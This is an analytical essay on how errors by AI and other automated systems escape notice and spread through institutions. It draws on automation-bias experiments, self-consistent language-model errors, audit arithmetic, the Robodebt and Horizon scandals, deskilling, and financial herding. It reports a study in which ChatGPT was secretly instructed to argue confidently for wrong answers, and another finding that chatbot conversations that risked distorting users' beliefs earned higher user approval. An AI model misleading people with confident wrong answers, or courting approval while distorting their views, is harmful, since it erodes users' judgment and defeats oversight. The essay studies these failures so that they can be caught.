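One study tested 15 models that judged whether statements were true, reading each judgment from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second way of reading the judgments it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An institution choosing a pair of models would have gained more by picking accurate ones than by picking ones from different families.

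The objection is largely right about the number of joint failures, which can fall even as errors become more correlated. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of cases, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Both are wrong on 2.8% of cases. If their successors are each wrong on 4% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 2.1%, so fewer people get two wrong answers.

For people who get a wrong answer, though, the second opinion has become much less useful. The second model in the newer pair repeats the first one's mistake 52% of the time, up from 28% in the older pair. Progress that fixes scattered mistakes but leaves a core of hard cases would produce this pattern, and the studies by Kim and Goel suggest that something like this has been happening.

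An agency would still be right to prefer the newer pair, as long as it keeps some check that does not depend on the models disagreeing. It may be tempted to cut the staff who read files because the newer pair is more accurate. Comparing the two models' answers would then be the only check left on the remaining errors, and nobody would open the file when both models accept the same wrong answer.

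## Failures that are hard to notice

When a claims program crashes, staff know within minutes because they can't work. If it awards a pensioner eleven million pounds a week, someone notices and calls the vendor. Failures like these interrupt the agency's reliance on the program. But when the program stops a man's payments because he missed an interview while having surgery, staff see no obvious sign of a mistake. The letter he receives has the correct name and interview date, and the agency's figures for the day look normal.

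A *hard-to-notice failure* is an error that produces no signal the institution would normally act on. The error can still be obvious to the person it affects. A man may know that something is wrong as soon as he opens a letter from an agency, but if nobody checks complaints for patterns, the agency will not notice the failure.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that organisations rarely adopt an obviously broken system on a large scale, so the systems in wide use tend to be those whose failures resemble ordinary work. They present this as a perspective and do not estimate how common such failures are. If they are right, a lack of visible failures is weak evidence that a system works. That would weaken the argument that incompetence limits itself because institutions see a system's failures and withdraw it.

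### How an error stays hidden

One cause is that the output looks right. Mistakes due to a lack of common sense are easy to spot when the whole situation is described right next to the answer. The car wash question fits the situation into a sentence or two, and people laughed at the answers straight away. The agency's letter doesn't mention surgery, so nothing about it looks absurd. An official who sees only the recommendation has almost no chance of noticing the mistake, though it would probably be obvious with the file open.

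An error can also stay hidden because evidence of it becomes available late or never. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank for loans. Its program approves 6,000, and 180 of them fail to repay, so the bank knows that 3% of its approvals were mistakes. It can't tell whether 500 or 3,000 of the 4,000 people it refused would have repaid, because they never got a loan. If the program wrongly treats a gap in somebody's address history as a sign of fraud, nobody with such a gap gets a loan. The next version of the program, which learns from the bank's own loans, then has no example of such a person repaying. The bank could find out by lending to a few refused applicants at random, but that costs money whenever the program was right. A parole board could hardly release prisoners at random to check its refusals.

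Failures can also go unnoticed because the people harmed don't complain or aren't believed. They may not know that a program was involved, may lack the time or money to complain, or may complain to someone who trusts the program over them. Some do not feel harmed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got higher approval than average. These were private conversations, not official decisions, but an agency that monitored its own chatbot by satisfaction scores could miss harm for the same reason.

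### People who check machines

Institutions usually respond to these worries by having a person check the output. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on how well this works. Complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and stop paying enough attention to the automated one. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which an official overlooks a problem because the program did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which she follows a wrong recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices were susceptible, that simple practice did not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

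More recent experiments have tested people who take advice from language models. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked alone, and others could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others.

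In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who could consult the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Participants who asked for its advice followed wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

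The 79.8% figure probably overstates the harm. People who worked alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the chatbot's wrong advice would probably have made the same mistake without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer, so the fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide to the harm. It amounts to one extra mistake for every seven puzzles.

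AI errors can mislead professionals too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Since only half of their cases came with flawed recommendations, the drop on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

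The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so we cannot tell from it whether the doctors would have done better with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did compare AI support with no support. Correct support greatly improved their decisions, but wrong support made them less accurate than they were without any.

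The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

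*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. In all four that found no bias, experts did the kind of work they do in their jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice on easy items were about 60% lower, after adjusting for age, sex, performance in practice rounds and attitudes to AI.

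Automation bias depends partly on how hard it is to check the AI's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. Opening a file that runs to thousands of pages takes a lot of extra effort, and an official with a quota has especially little time for it.

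In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. This is a substantial improvement, though they still followed most of it. But immediate feedback requires somebody who already knows the right answer. A benefits official who stops the wrong person's payments may never find out, even though she quickly learns when she has missed her quota.

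### Asking the model again

A simple way to test a language model's answer is to ask the same question several times. Answers the model has little basis for tend to change, and developers use this variation as a warning sign. The method fails on *self-consistent errors*, which are wrong answers that a model repeats on every attempt. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.6, fifteen more attempts will almost never all repeat it. If the probability is 0.99, all fifteen will repeat it 86% of the time, and anyone who takes agreement as a sign of truth will trust the error more than before.

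Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for self-consistent errors in models' answers to trivia and science questions. They took each model's most likely answer, generated 15 more with some randomness, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. In two families of models, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Asking the same question repeatedly could therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' mistakes.

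They also scored methods of detecting errors by the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would score 0.5. A method that measures how much a model's answers vary scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. At the lowest scores, it rated the right answer as more suspicious more often than not.

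A second model can help an agency notice errors that the first makes consistently. The larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is compatible with the evidence that models from different companies often fail together, because it is a much stricter test. Llama had to give the same wrong answer every time, to questions with many possible wrong answers, whereas a multiple-choice test offers only a few. If the second model gives a different wrong answer, the disagreement at least gives the agency a reason to check. But a yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong will agree.

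### How many files an auditor must open

An agency can also have someone check a random sample of decisions. If a fraction *p* of decisions are wrong and the reviewer recognises every error, the chance that *n* checks find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

If the reviewer recognises only a fraction *r* of the errors she sees, *p* becomes *p* × *r*. For small error rates, the answer is close to 3 / (*p* × *r*).

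| Error rate | Errors the reviewer recognises | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 299 |
| 1% | 30% | 998 |
| 0.1% | All | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 9,985 |
| Any | None | No number is enough |

A recognition rate of 30% is plausible, since people in Shaw and Nave's third experiment rejected between 20% and 42% of wrong advice. The last row describes a reviewer who never recognizes the kind of error the program makes. This reviewer might be a second model that makes the same mistake, or an official whose checklist leaves out the relevant question, as the checklist for automated death benefits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs did. Either could check every decision the agency made and report no errors of that kind.

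The agency can't tell from a clean audit which row it is in. It could estimate the recognition rate by planting errors, but it can plant only errors that somebody has thought of.

Rare errors are much easier to find if you know where to look. Suppose one claimant in a thousand misses an interview because of a hospital stay, and the program gets all those cases wrong and all others right. A random audit needs 2,995 files for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. An official who suspects the problem can pull the files that mention a hospital stay and a missed interview, and she will find an error in the first one. Such suspicions come from people who know the work, so they become rarer if the agency stops employing those people.

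### Robodebt

The Australian government scheme known as Robodebt tried to recover overpaid benefits. The amount a person was entitled to depended on what they earned each fortnight. The scheme averaged a person's yearly income from tax records across the fortnights and treated the difference from what they had reported as undeclared earnings.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits. The tax record and the division are both correct, but the debt is false. People in her position had to disprove the debt by showing what they had really earned each fortnight, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

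Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that the method assumed stable earnings, which many students and casual workers don't have. He thought it lacked basic common sense. The scheme's designers were people with physical experience of the world, and some had presumably had summer jobs, but they still made this assumption.

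From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Broker Daily's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’* (2023). BBC's *Robodebt* describes people who took out loans, sold their cars or spent their savings to pay. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* links the scheme to suicides.

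In January and February 2015, before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, the Department of Social Services warned the department designing it that the scheme might need a change in the law, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use income averaging, and the inquiry found the proposal misleading.

Outsiders also noticed early, and by the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it continued the scheme. Tribunal rulings at that level were not public, so other people with similar debts did not learn of them. In an interview with the University of Sydney (2023), Carney said that the tribunal had dealt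 with just 0.05% of the unlawful debts.

A Federal Court case ended the scheme. Deanna Amato, a Melbourne woman represented by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it was unlawful. In 2020, nearly five years after the first warnings, the government settled a class action, reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging, and apologised, according to an overview from APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator.

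The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, examined the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner as checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing. The main problem can't have been too few checks. If there were 470,000 wrongly issued debts, the figure in Crikey's *Cut Through podcast transcript 20 March 2026* (2026), 0.05% of that number is about 235. Checking 235 debts at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error even if only 1.3% of debts were wrong, and the actual error rate was far higher. Individual officials, lawyers and tribunal members recognised the error, but each ruling settled one person's debt and left the method unchanged.

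### Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls in their accounts. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village post office in Hampshire, followed the helpline's instructions for fixing a £2,000 shortfall, and it doubled. She could not show where the money had gone, and she pleaded guilty to false accounting in exchange for the Post Office dropping a theft charge.

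Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, about 700 of them after prosecutions by the Post Office itself. Many others paid the shortfalls from their own savings. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He estimated that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

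These guilty pleas and repayments made the error harder to notice. Anyone at head office who doubted Horizon's shortfalls could see that hundreds of sub-postmasters had admitted offences or paid up. A good new accounting system would also have led to a rise in detected theft. Helpline staff often told sub-postmasters who rang that nobody else was having this problem, and many of them believed it.

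Fujitsu engineers knew early on that Horizon had bugs. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could produce false shortfalls, while the Post Office kept insisting that its data were accurate. In 2013 Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm the Post Office had hired, reported defects that had affected 76 branches. That summer a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence in its prosecutions without disclosing bugs he knew about. The Post Office brought far fewer cases after that, but it did not tell the people it had already convicted.

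English law made their position worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's error logs. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. Ten years later, 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster who had been complaining since 2000, obtained the logs through litigation. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed Hamilton's conviction and 38 others in 2021. Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024, after a television drama made the story famous.

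Horizon usually worked, which made the sub-postmasters harder to believe. But suppose an extremely reliable system handles six million transactions a day and gets only one in a million wrong. It still makes more than 2,000 errors a year. A manager therefore can't infer from the system's reliability that a particular sub-postmaster must be a thief. The manager would need to know how many of the unexplained shortfalls come from theft and how many from bugs, which can't be worked out from the system's overall reliability.

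### What these cases show about AI

Neither case involved a language model or any other system that learns from data. Horizon had software bugs, and Robodebt estimated fortnightly income by dividing annual income by 26. The cases are very weak evidence about whether AI makes more mistakes than other software, or different ones. They are much better evidence about institutions, because both institutions kept relying on wrong output for years after people inside them had good reason to know it was wrong. An embodiment sceptic could reasonably add that grounding had nothing to do with either failure.

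The reasoning about reliability still applies to AI. If a better model makes fewer mistakes, the people harmed by the remaining ones will find it harder to convince anyone that the model was wrong.

A language model's errors could also be harder to trace to a common cause. Robodebt applied the same faulty rule to everyone, so victims could compare their letters and a lawyer could state the fault in one sentence. A model that handles unusual cases badly might stop one person's payments because of an operation, another's because of a funeral and a third's because of a flooded road. If it gave each of them a different plausible reason, they would have some trouble recognising that they had the same problem.

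Some faults, however, are easier to find in an AI model than in a human official. An agency can run a model on thousands of old files, change a single fact in each and see whether the decisions change as they should. Nobody can do this with an official, who would remember the first version of each file and has limited working hours. The test could reveal in an afternoon a fault that would take years to emerge from complaints, provided that the agency thinks of the right fact to change and wants to know the answer.

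### When appeals, audits and reporters work

Outsiders exposed both scandals, and an inspector general found the defective letters at Veterans Affairs. A defender of delegation can fairly reply that no institution has ever caught all its own errors, which is why appeals, audits and journalists exist.

Appeals work when the person affected knows about the decision, believes it is wrong and has the means to contest it. They do not catch errors that benefit the person affected, and they seldom help a job applicant who never learns why she got no interview. Even a successful appeal corrects only one case unless somebody connects it with others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme addressed this problem in several of its 57 recommendations. It wanted the appeals tribunal to publish first-instance rulings with wider legal significance, and departments to alert senior officials to important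 ones.

Audits can find errors that nobody complains about, as long as the errors are fairly common and the auditors have a standard independent of the system. Auditors also need honest answers from the institution. The royal commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme recommended creating a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, who had investigated the scheme while it was still running.

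Journalists are good at exposing errors that hurt many people in a similar way, especially when those people can find each other and tell a clear story. They picked up Robodebt quickly but took about ten years to reach Horizon. Courts can force an institution to hand over its records, which mattered more than anything else in Horizon's case, but litigation is slow and very expensive. The Post Office settled with the 555 claimants for £57.75 million, most of which went to legal and funding costs.

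We can't tell from two scandals that came to light how many others stayed hidden. The errors least likely to reach a court or a newspaper are rare, affect people in different ways, or leave no record of what would otherwise have happened. To look for these, an agency could pick files at random and have an official decide each one afresh, without seeing the program's output. This would find some errors that nobody had complained about, including those in the claimant's favour, though it would miss anything the file left out. At forty minutes each, 299 files would take one official about five weeks.

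## Fragility: when errors become a failure of the institution

An agency that finds a fault in its claims program still has to put things right for the people affected, and its error rate is a poor measure of whether it can.

An institution is *fragile* if its losses grow faster than the size of a shock, or if it cannot recover after one. A shock is anything that causes unusually many failures at once, such as a faulty update or a vendor's bankruptcy. An *unreliable* office makes frequent small errors but may cope with them indefinitely. A *vulnerable* office is exposed to attack, for example because its staff all share one password. The shock that brings down a fragile office can be an attack or an ordinary change to a form.

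### An accurate agency that recovers slowly

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a week by hand and gets 4% of them wrong. Each week 400 people need a correction, and the appeals team can make 600. The agency then buys a program that decides the claims and gets only 1% wrong. Now 100 people a week need a correction, so the agency reasonably cuts the appeals team to a size that can make 120.

One week a hospital changes its discharge form, and the program wrongly stops 2,000 payments. The team can make only 20 corrections a week beyond the usual 100, so it takes 100 weeks to clear a backlog that the old team would have cleared in ten.

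In general, if a shock causes *N* extra errors and the team can make *c* more corrections a week than it normally needs to, the backlog starts at *N* and clears after *N*/*c* weeks. On average, *N*/2 people are waiting during that time. Adding up everybody's wait gives:

total waiting = *N*² / (2*c*)

| | By hand | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Normal error rate | 4% | 1% |
| Spare corrections per week | 200 | 20 |
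| Total waiting after 2,000 extra errors | 10,000 weeks | 100,000 weeks |
| Total waiting after 4,000 extra errors | 40,000 weeks | 400,000 weeks |

Doubling the size of a shock quadruples the total waiting time, and if the team has no spare capacity, the backlog never clears. Almost any queue behaves like this, so the old agency was somewhat fragile too, but the new one is ten times worse at absorbing the same fault. The new agency is also far more accurate, making about 7,200 mistakes even in the year of the fault, compared with 20,800 in an ordinary year when the work was done by hand.

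A real agency would hire or borrow people to clear the backlog, but it can do so only if enough people still know how to decide a claim. The agency could test this by switching the program off for a day and counting how many claims the staff decide.

### Losing the fallback

An institution's *fallback* is the people, skills, records and procedures that let it work without the delegated system. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, explained how automation can weaken this fallback. Engineers who thought human operators unreliable automated whatever they could. They left the operator to do the remaining tasks, watch the controls, and take over if the controls failed.

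Taking over is harder for someone who has only been watching. Manual skill decays without practice, so a formerly experienced operator may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Rarely used knowledge is also hard to recall. The operator needs to know what the plant has been doing, too, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. In a sudden emergency, the operator has no time to do that and needs more skill than usual.

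Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. If so, an institution that copes well with a breakdown two years after automating has learned little about how it will cope after twenty years. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

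She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A simulator can teach general strategies, but it can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Her final irony is that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. A manager would struggle to justify that spending for a claims program that is right 99% of the time.

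Later laboratory experiments mostly support her. In a pooled analysis of 18 of them, more automation went with better performance while the system worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51) and worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). The second correlation was −0.90 in experiments where the more automated system chose actions instead of just analysing information, which is roughly the step from information to recommendation on the ladder of delegation. But the −0.90 seems to rest on only two experiments, and most of the 18 used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

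### Doctors with and without AI

Evidence from people doing their real jobs is scarcer. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study. It concerned colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The AI was then on for some days and off for others, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. After adjustment for differences between the patients, such as age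 and sex, the odds of finding one were about 31% lower.

Once the centres had AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it and 22.4% when they didn't. Both rates were lower than the centres' rate before they had AI, although the difference between AI-assisted examinations and the earlier ones was not statistically significant after adjustment. Anyone who compared only the two later groups would conclude that AI helps, but delegating to AI may have lowered the unassisted detection rate they would be comparing it with.

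Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may simply have been busier (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Examinations at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

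A Norwegian trial is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, which is not a significant change. Less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but their results afterwards did not differ significantly from before.

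The two results are compatible. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. If they are right, a hospital whose AI breaks down would perform worse for a few weeks or months and then recover. But the doctors in both studies had practised without AI before they got it, so neither study tests Bainbridge's worry about the generation that never practises without it.

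### Tight coupling

Skilled staff can do little if a failure spreads faster than they can act. The sociologist Charles Perrow included this problem in his theory of disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a *complex* system, parts interact in ways that operators don't expect and can't immediately see. In a *tightly coupled* system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few substitutes if something goes wrong. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident in which several small faults combine. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system works, not because they are frequent.

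Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled. Perrow classed welfare agencies as complex too, but loosely coupled. The coupling was loose because a file could sit in a tray for a week, a claimant could phone, and an official could pay now and sort out the evidence later.

Delegation can remove this slack without anyone deciding to. Suppose a faulty system wrongly orders 100 payments a day to be stopped, and staff discover the fault after six days. If each stop takes effect ten days after the decision, staff can cancel all 600 before anyone loses a payment. If stops take effect immediately, 600 people have already lost one. An agency could keep much of the benefit of speed by delaying only the stops and letting awards go through immediately.

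Perrow's critics pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but go for years with few serious accidents, and credited constant training and overlapping checks. This is a good objection to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it offers less reassurance to an institution that bought a program to spend less on training and checks.

### When one office relies on another

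A mistake usually spreads beyond the office that made it. For example, the man who missed an interview while having surgery loses his payments. The housing office then sees that he no longer qualifies for benefits and cancels his rent support. His landlord reports the arrears to a credit agency, and a bank's program refuses him an overdraft. Only the first office made a mistake, but it spread because each of the others treated the previous one's output as fact. This can happen even when the institutions don't share a model.

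*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a similar process, called a *cascade*, inside a single AI product. In a hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's software classifies the situation as a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about a mental health case. Neumann and Singh don't estimate how often cascades happen, but they note that each party usually sees and controls only its own part of the chain. This difficulty seems at least as great when the parties are separate institutions.

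Correcting the original mistake may not undo its consequences. The benefits agency can restore the man's payments without the credit agency hearing of it. An official who reviews his case will find cancelled rent support, arrears and a refused overdraft, and may count them as three more signs of trouble, though all three come from one missed interview. If the benefits agency's own program uses credit records, it may treat the consequences of the agency's mistake as evidence for the original decision.

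### Herding in financial markets

Financial institutions act quickly and constantly react to one another. *Herding* is many investors buying or selling the same thing at the same time. It is dangerous partly because each sale lowers the price, and other investors respond to the lower price.

Suppose ten funds each sell when the price has fallen by a set limit, and each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. If their limits are 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%, bad news that lowers the price by 2% makes one fund sell, and the total fall is 3%. If all ten funds use a model with a 2% limit, they all sell and the total fall is 12%. With this shared model, news that lowers the price by 1.9% causes no sales, so the market looks very calm until a slightly larger shock causes a fall more than six times as large.

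Investors can act alike without AI. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%. A presidential task force partly blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy in which large investors followed similar rules for selling as prices fell.

Regulators worry that AI could make such episodes more likely. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, listed market correlations and dependence on a few suppliers among the vulnerabilities that AI might worsen. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that AI could cause correlated behaviour, according to GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*.

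Authorities are far behind in measuring these risks. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes a survey that drew 28 responses, nearly all from national authorities. A large majority of respondents collected data on who uses AI, but few collected any on market correlations, and some of those only asked firms to rank herding against other risks. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Even counting models is difficult, because some firms that buy a model and modify it will report it as the supplier's and others as their own.

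Financial firms may not yet use the technology enough to cause much herding. The FSB found that firms were adopting generative AI cautiously, with apparently limited use in critical functions. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) warns that risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as more firms intend to expand their use of advanced AI. The committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

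The Bank is also running simulations, and Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that they will focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs. A simulation can show what would happen if firms' models were alike. To measure how alike they are, regulators could give many firms the same market scenario, have each run it through its own models, and compare the resulting trades. Until somebody does this, the claim that AI will make herding worse is a conjecture, because human traders also copy each other and a varied set of models might do so less.

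Shared suppliers are a more concrete concern, because one supplier's failure can disrupt many firms even if their models give different answers. Britain has legal powers to oversee suppliers it designates as critical to the financial system. According to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), Meg Hillier, who chairs parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that these powers were "sitting unused". A minister expected the first designations during 2026.

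In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that he put the cyber risk from advanced AI ahead of other threats to the financial system and urged firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Cyber risk comes from vulnerability, but fragility determines how much damage a successful attack does. In June the FSB (2026) had proposed 12 sound practices for how financial institutions govern, develop and use AI. These should make individual firms safer, but a firm could presumably follow all 12 and still sell at the same moment as its rivals.

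### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case that institutions will cope. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, however fast the models improve, and especially slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators demand evidence.

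Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI without reading every output, by using audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system can access. Since nobody can predict which failures will occur, they would rather strengthen society's ability to absorb them than confine powerful AI to a few trusted companies, which could itself create single points of failure.

Much of the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which adoption is slow. Banks are cautious about using generative AI for critical work, and Klarna brought people back when its AI assistant lowered the quality of its service. After the 1987 crash, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which restore some slack to the market by halting trading when prices fall too far. The account fits less well with the Pentagon's expansion of its Maven system shortly after the Minab strike, or with the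 US Department of Veterans Affairs' decision to expand automation after auditors had reported its defects.

Slowness helps if institutions use the time to notice early failures and learn from them. The sepsis tool was easy enough to check because doctors eventually find out which patients have sepsis. A bank doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans, so five years without visible trouble would make it more confident even though it had learned very little about whether those refusals were right.

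Institutions also learn best when failures come a few at a time. One hospital's failure can warn the others, and they can lend it staff. If the hospitals all rely on the same model, or on models that make similar errors, the first obvious failure may hit all of them at once. They would then have no earlier failure to learn from and no unaffected hospital to ask for help.

Slow adoption may even do more damage than fast adoption to an agency's ability to fall back on working by hand. An agency that stops replacing officials who retire can lose that ability over twenty years without any year's budget showing a decision to give it up, whereas everyone would see the loss if it replaced all its officials in one weekend.

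Fragile institutions need audits, fail-safes and varied suppliers. But it is doubtful that experience will push them to adopt these remedies in time, because correlated and hard-to-notice errors deprive them of that experience.

### What would make the damage permanent

Institutions can often repair financial harm. The Australian government cancelled the debts it raised under Robodebt, and the British government is compensating sub-postmasters, though no payment can bring back those who killed themselves. The institutions responsible survived both scandals. An institution's own failure becomes permanent when it loses something it needs to rebuild.

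The most obvious example is people who can teach the work. Suppose an agency needs 400 officials who can decide a claim from the full file. Each can train three others in a year, and the trainees can teach from the following year. If ten such officials remain, there will be 40 after one year, 160 after two and 640 after three. If none remain, the agency cannot start. It could hire from another agency or bring back retired officials, but not if every agency let its experts go a generation ago. Recovery that would have been slow can therefore become impossible when agencies all cut the same staff. Keeping ten officials who still decide claims themselves is a cheap way to avoid this.

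The agency also needs records that don't come from the program. If it kept the summaries and deleted the original documents, newly trained officials couldn't tell which past decisions were wrong. And somebody needs the authority and the money to switch the program off. A government that has spent the savings from automation may not be able to afford to, even after everyone agrees that the program is faulty.

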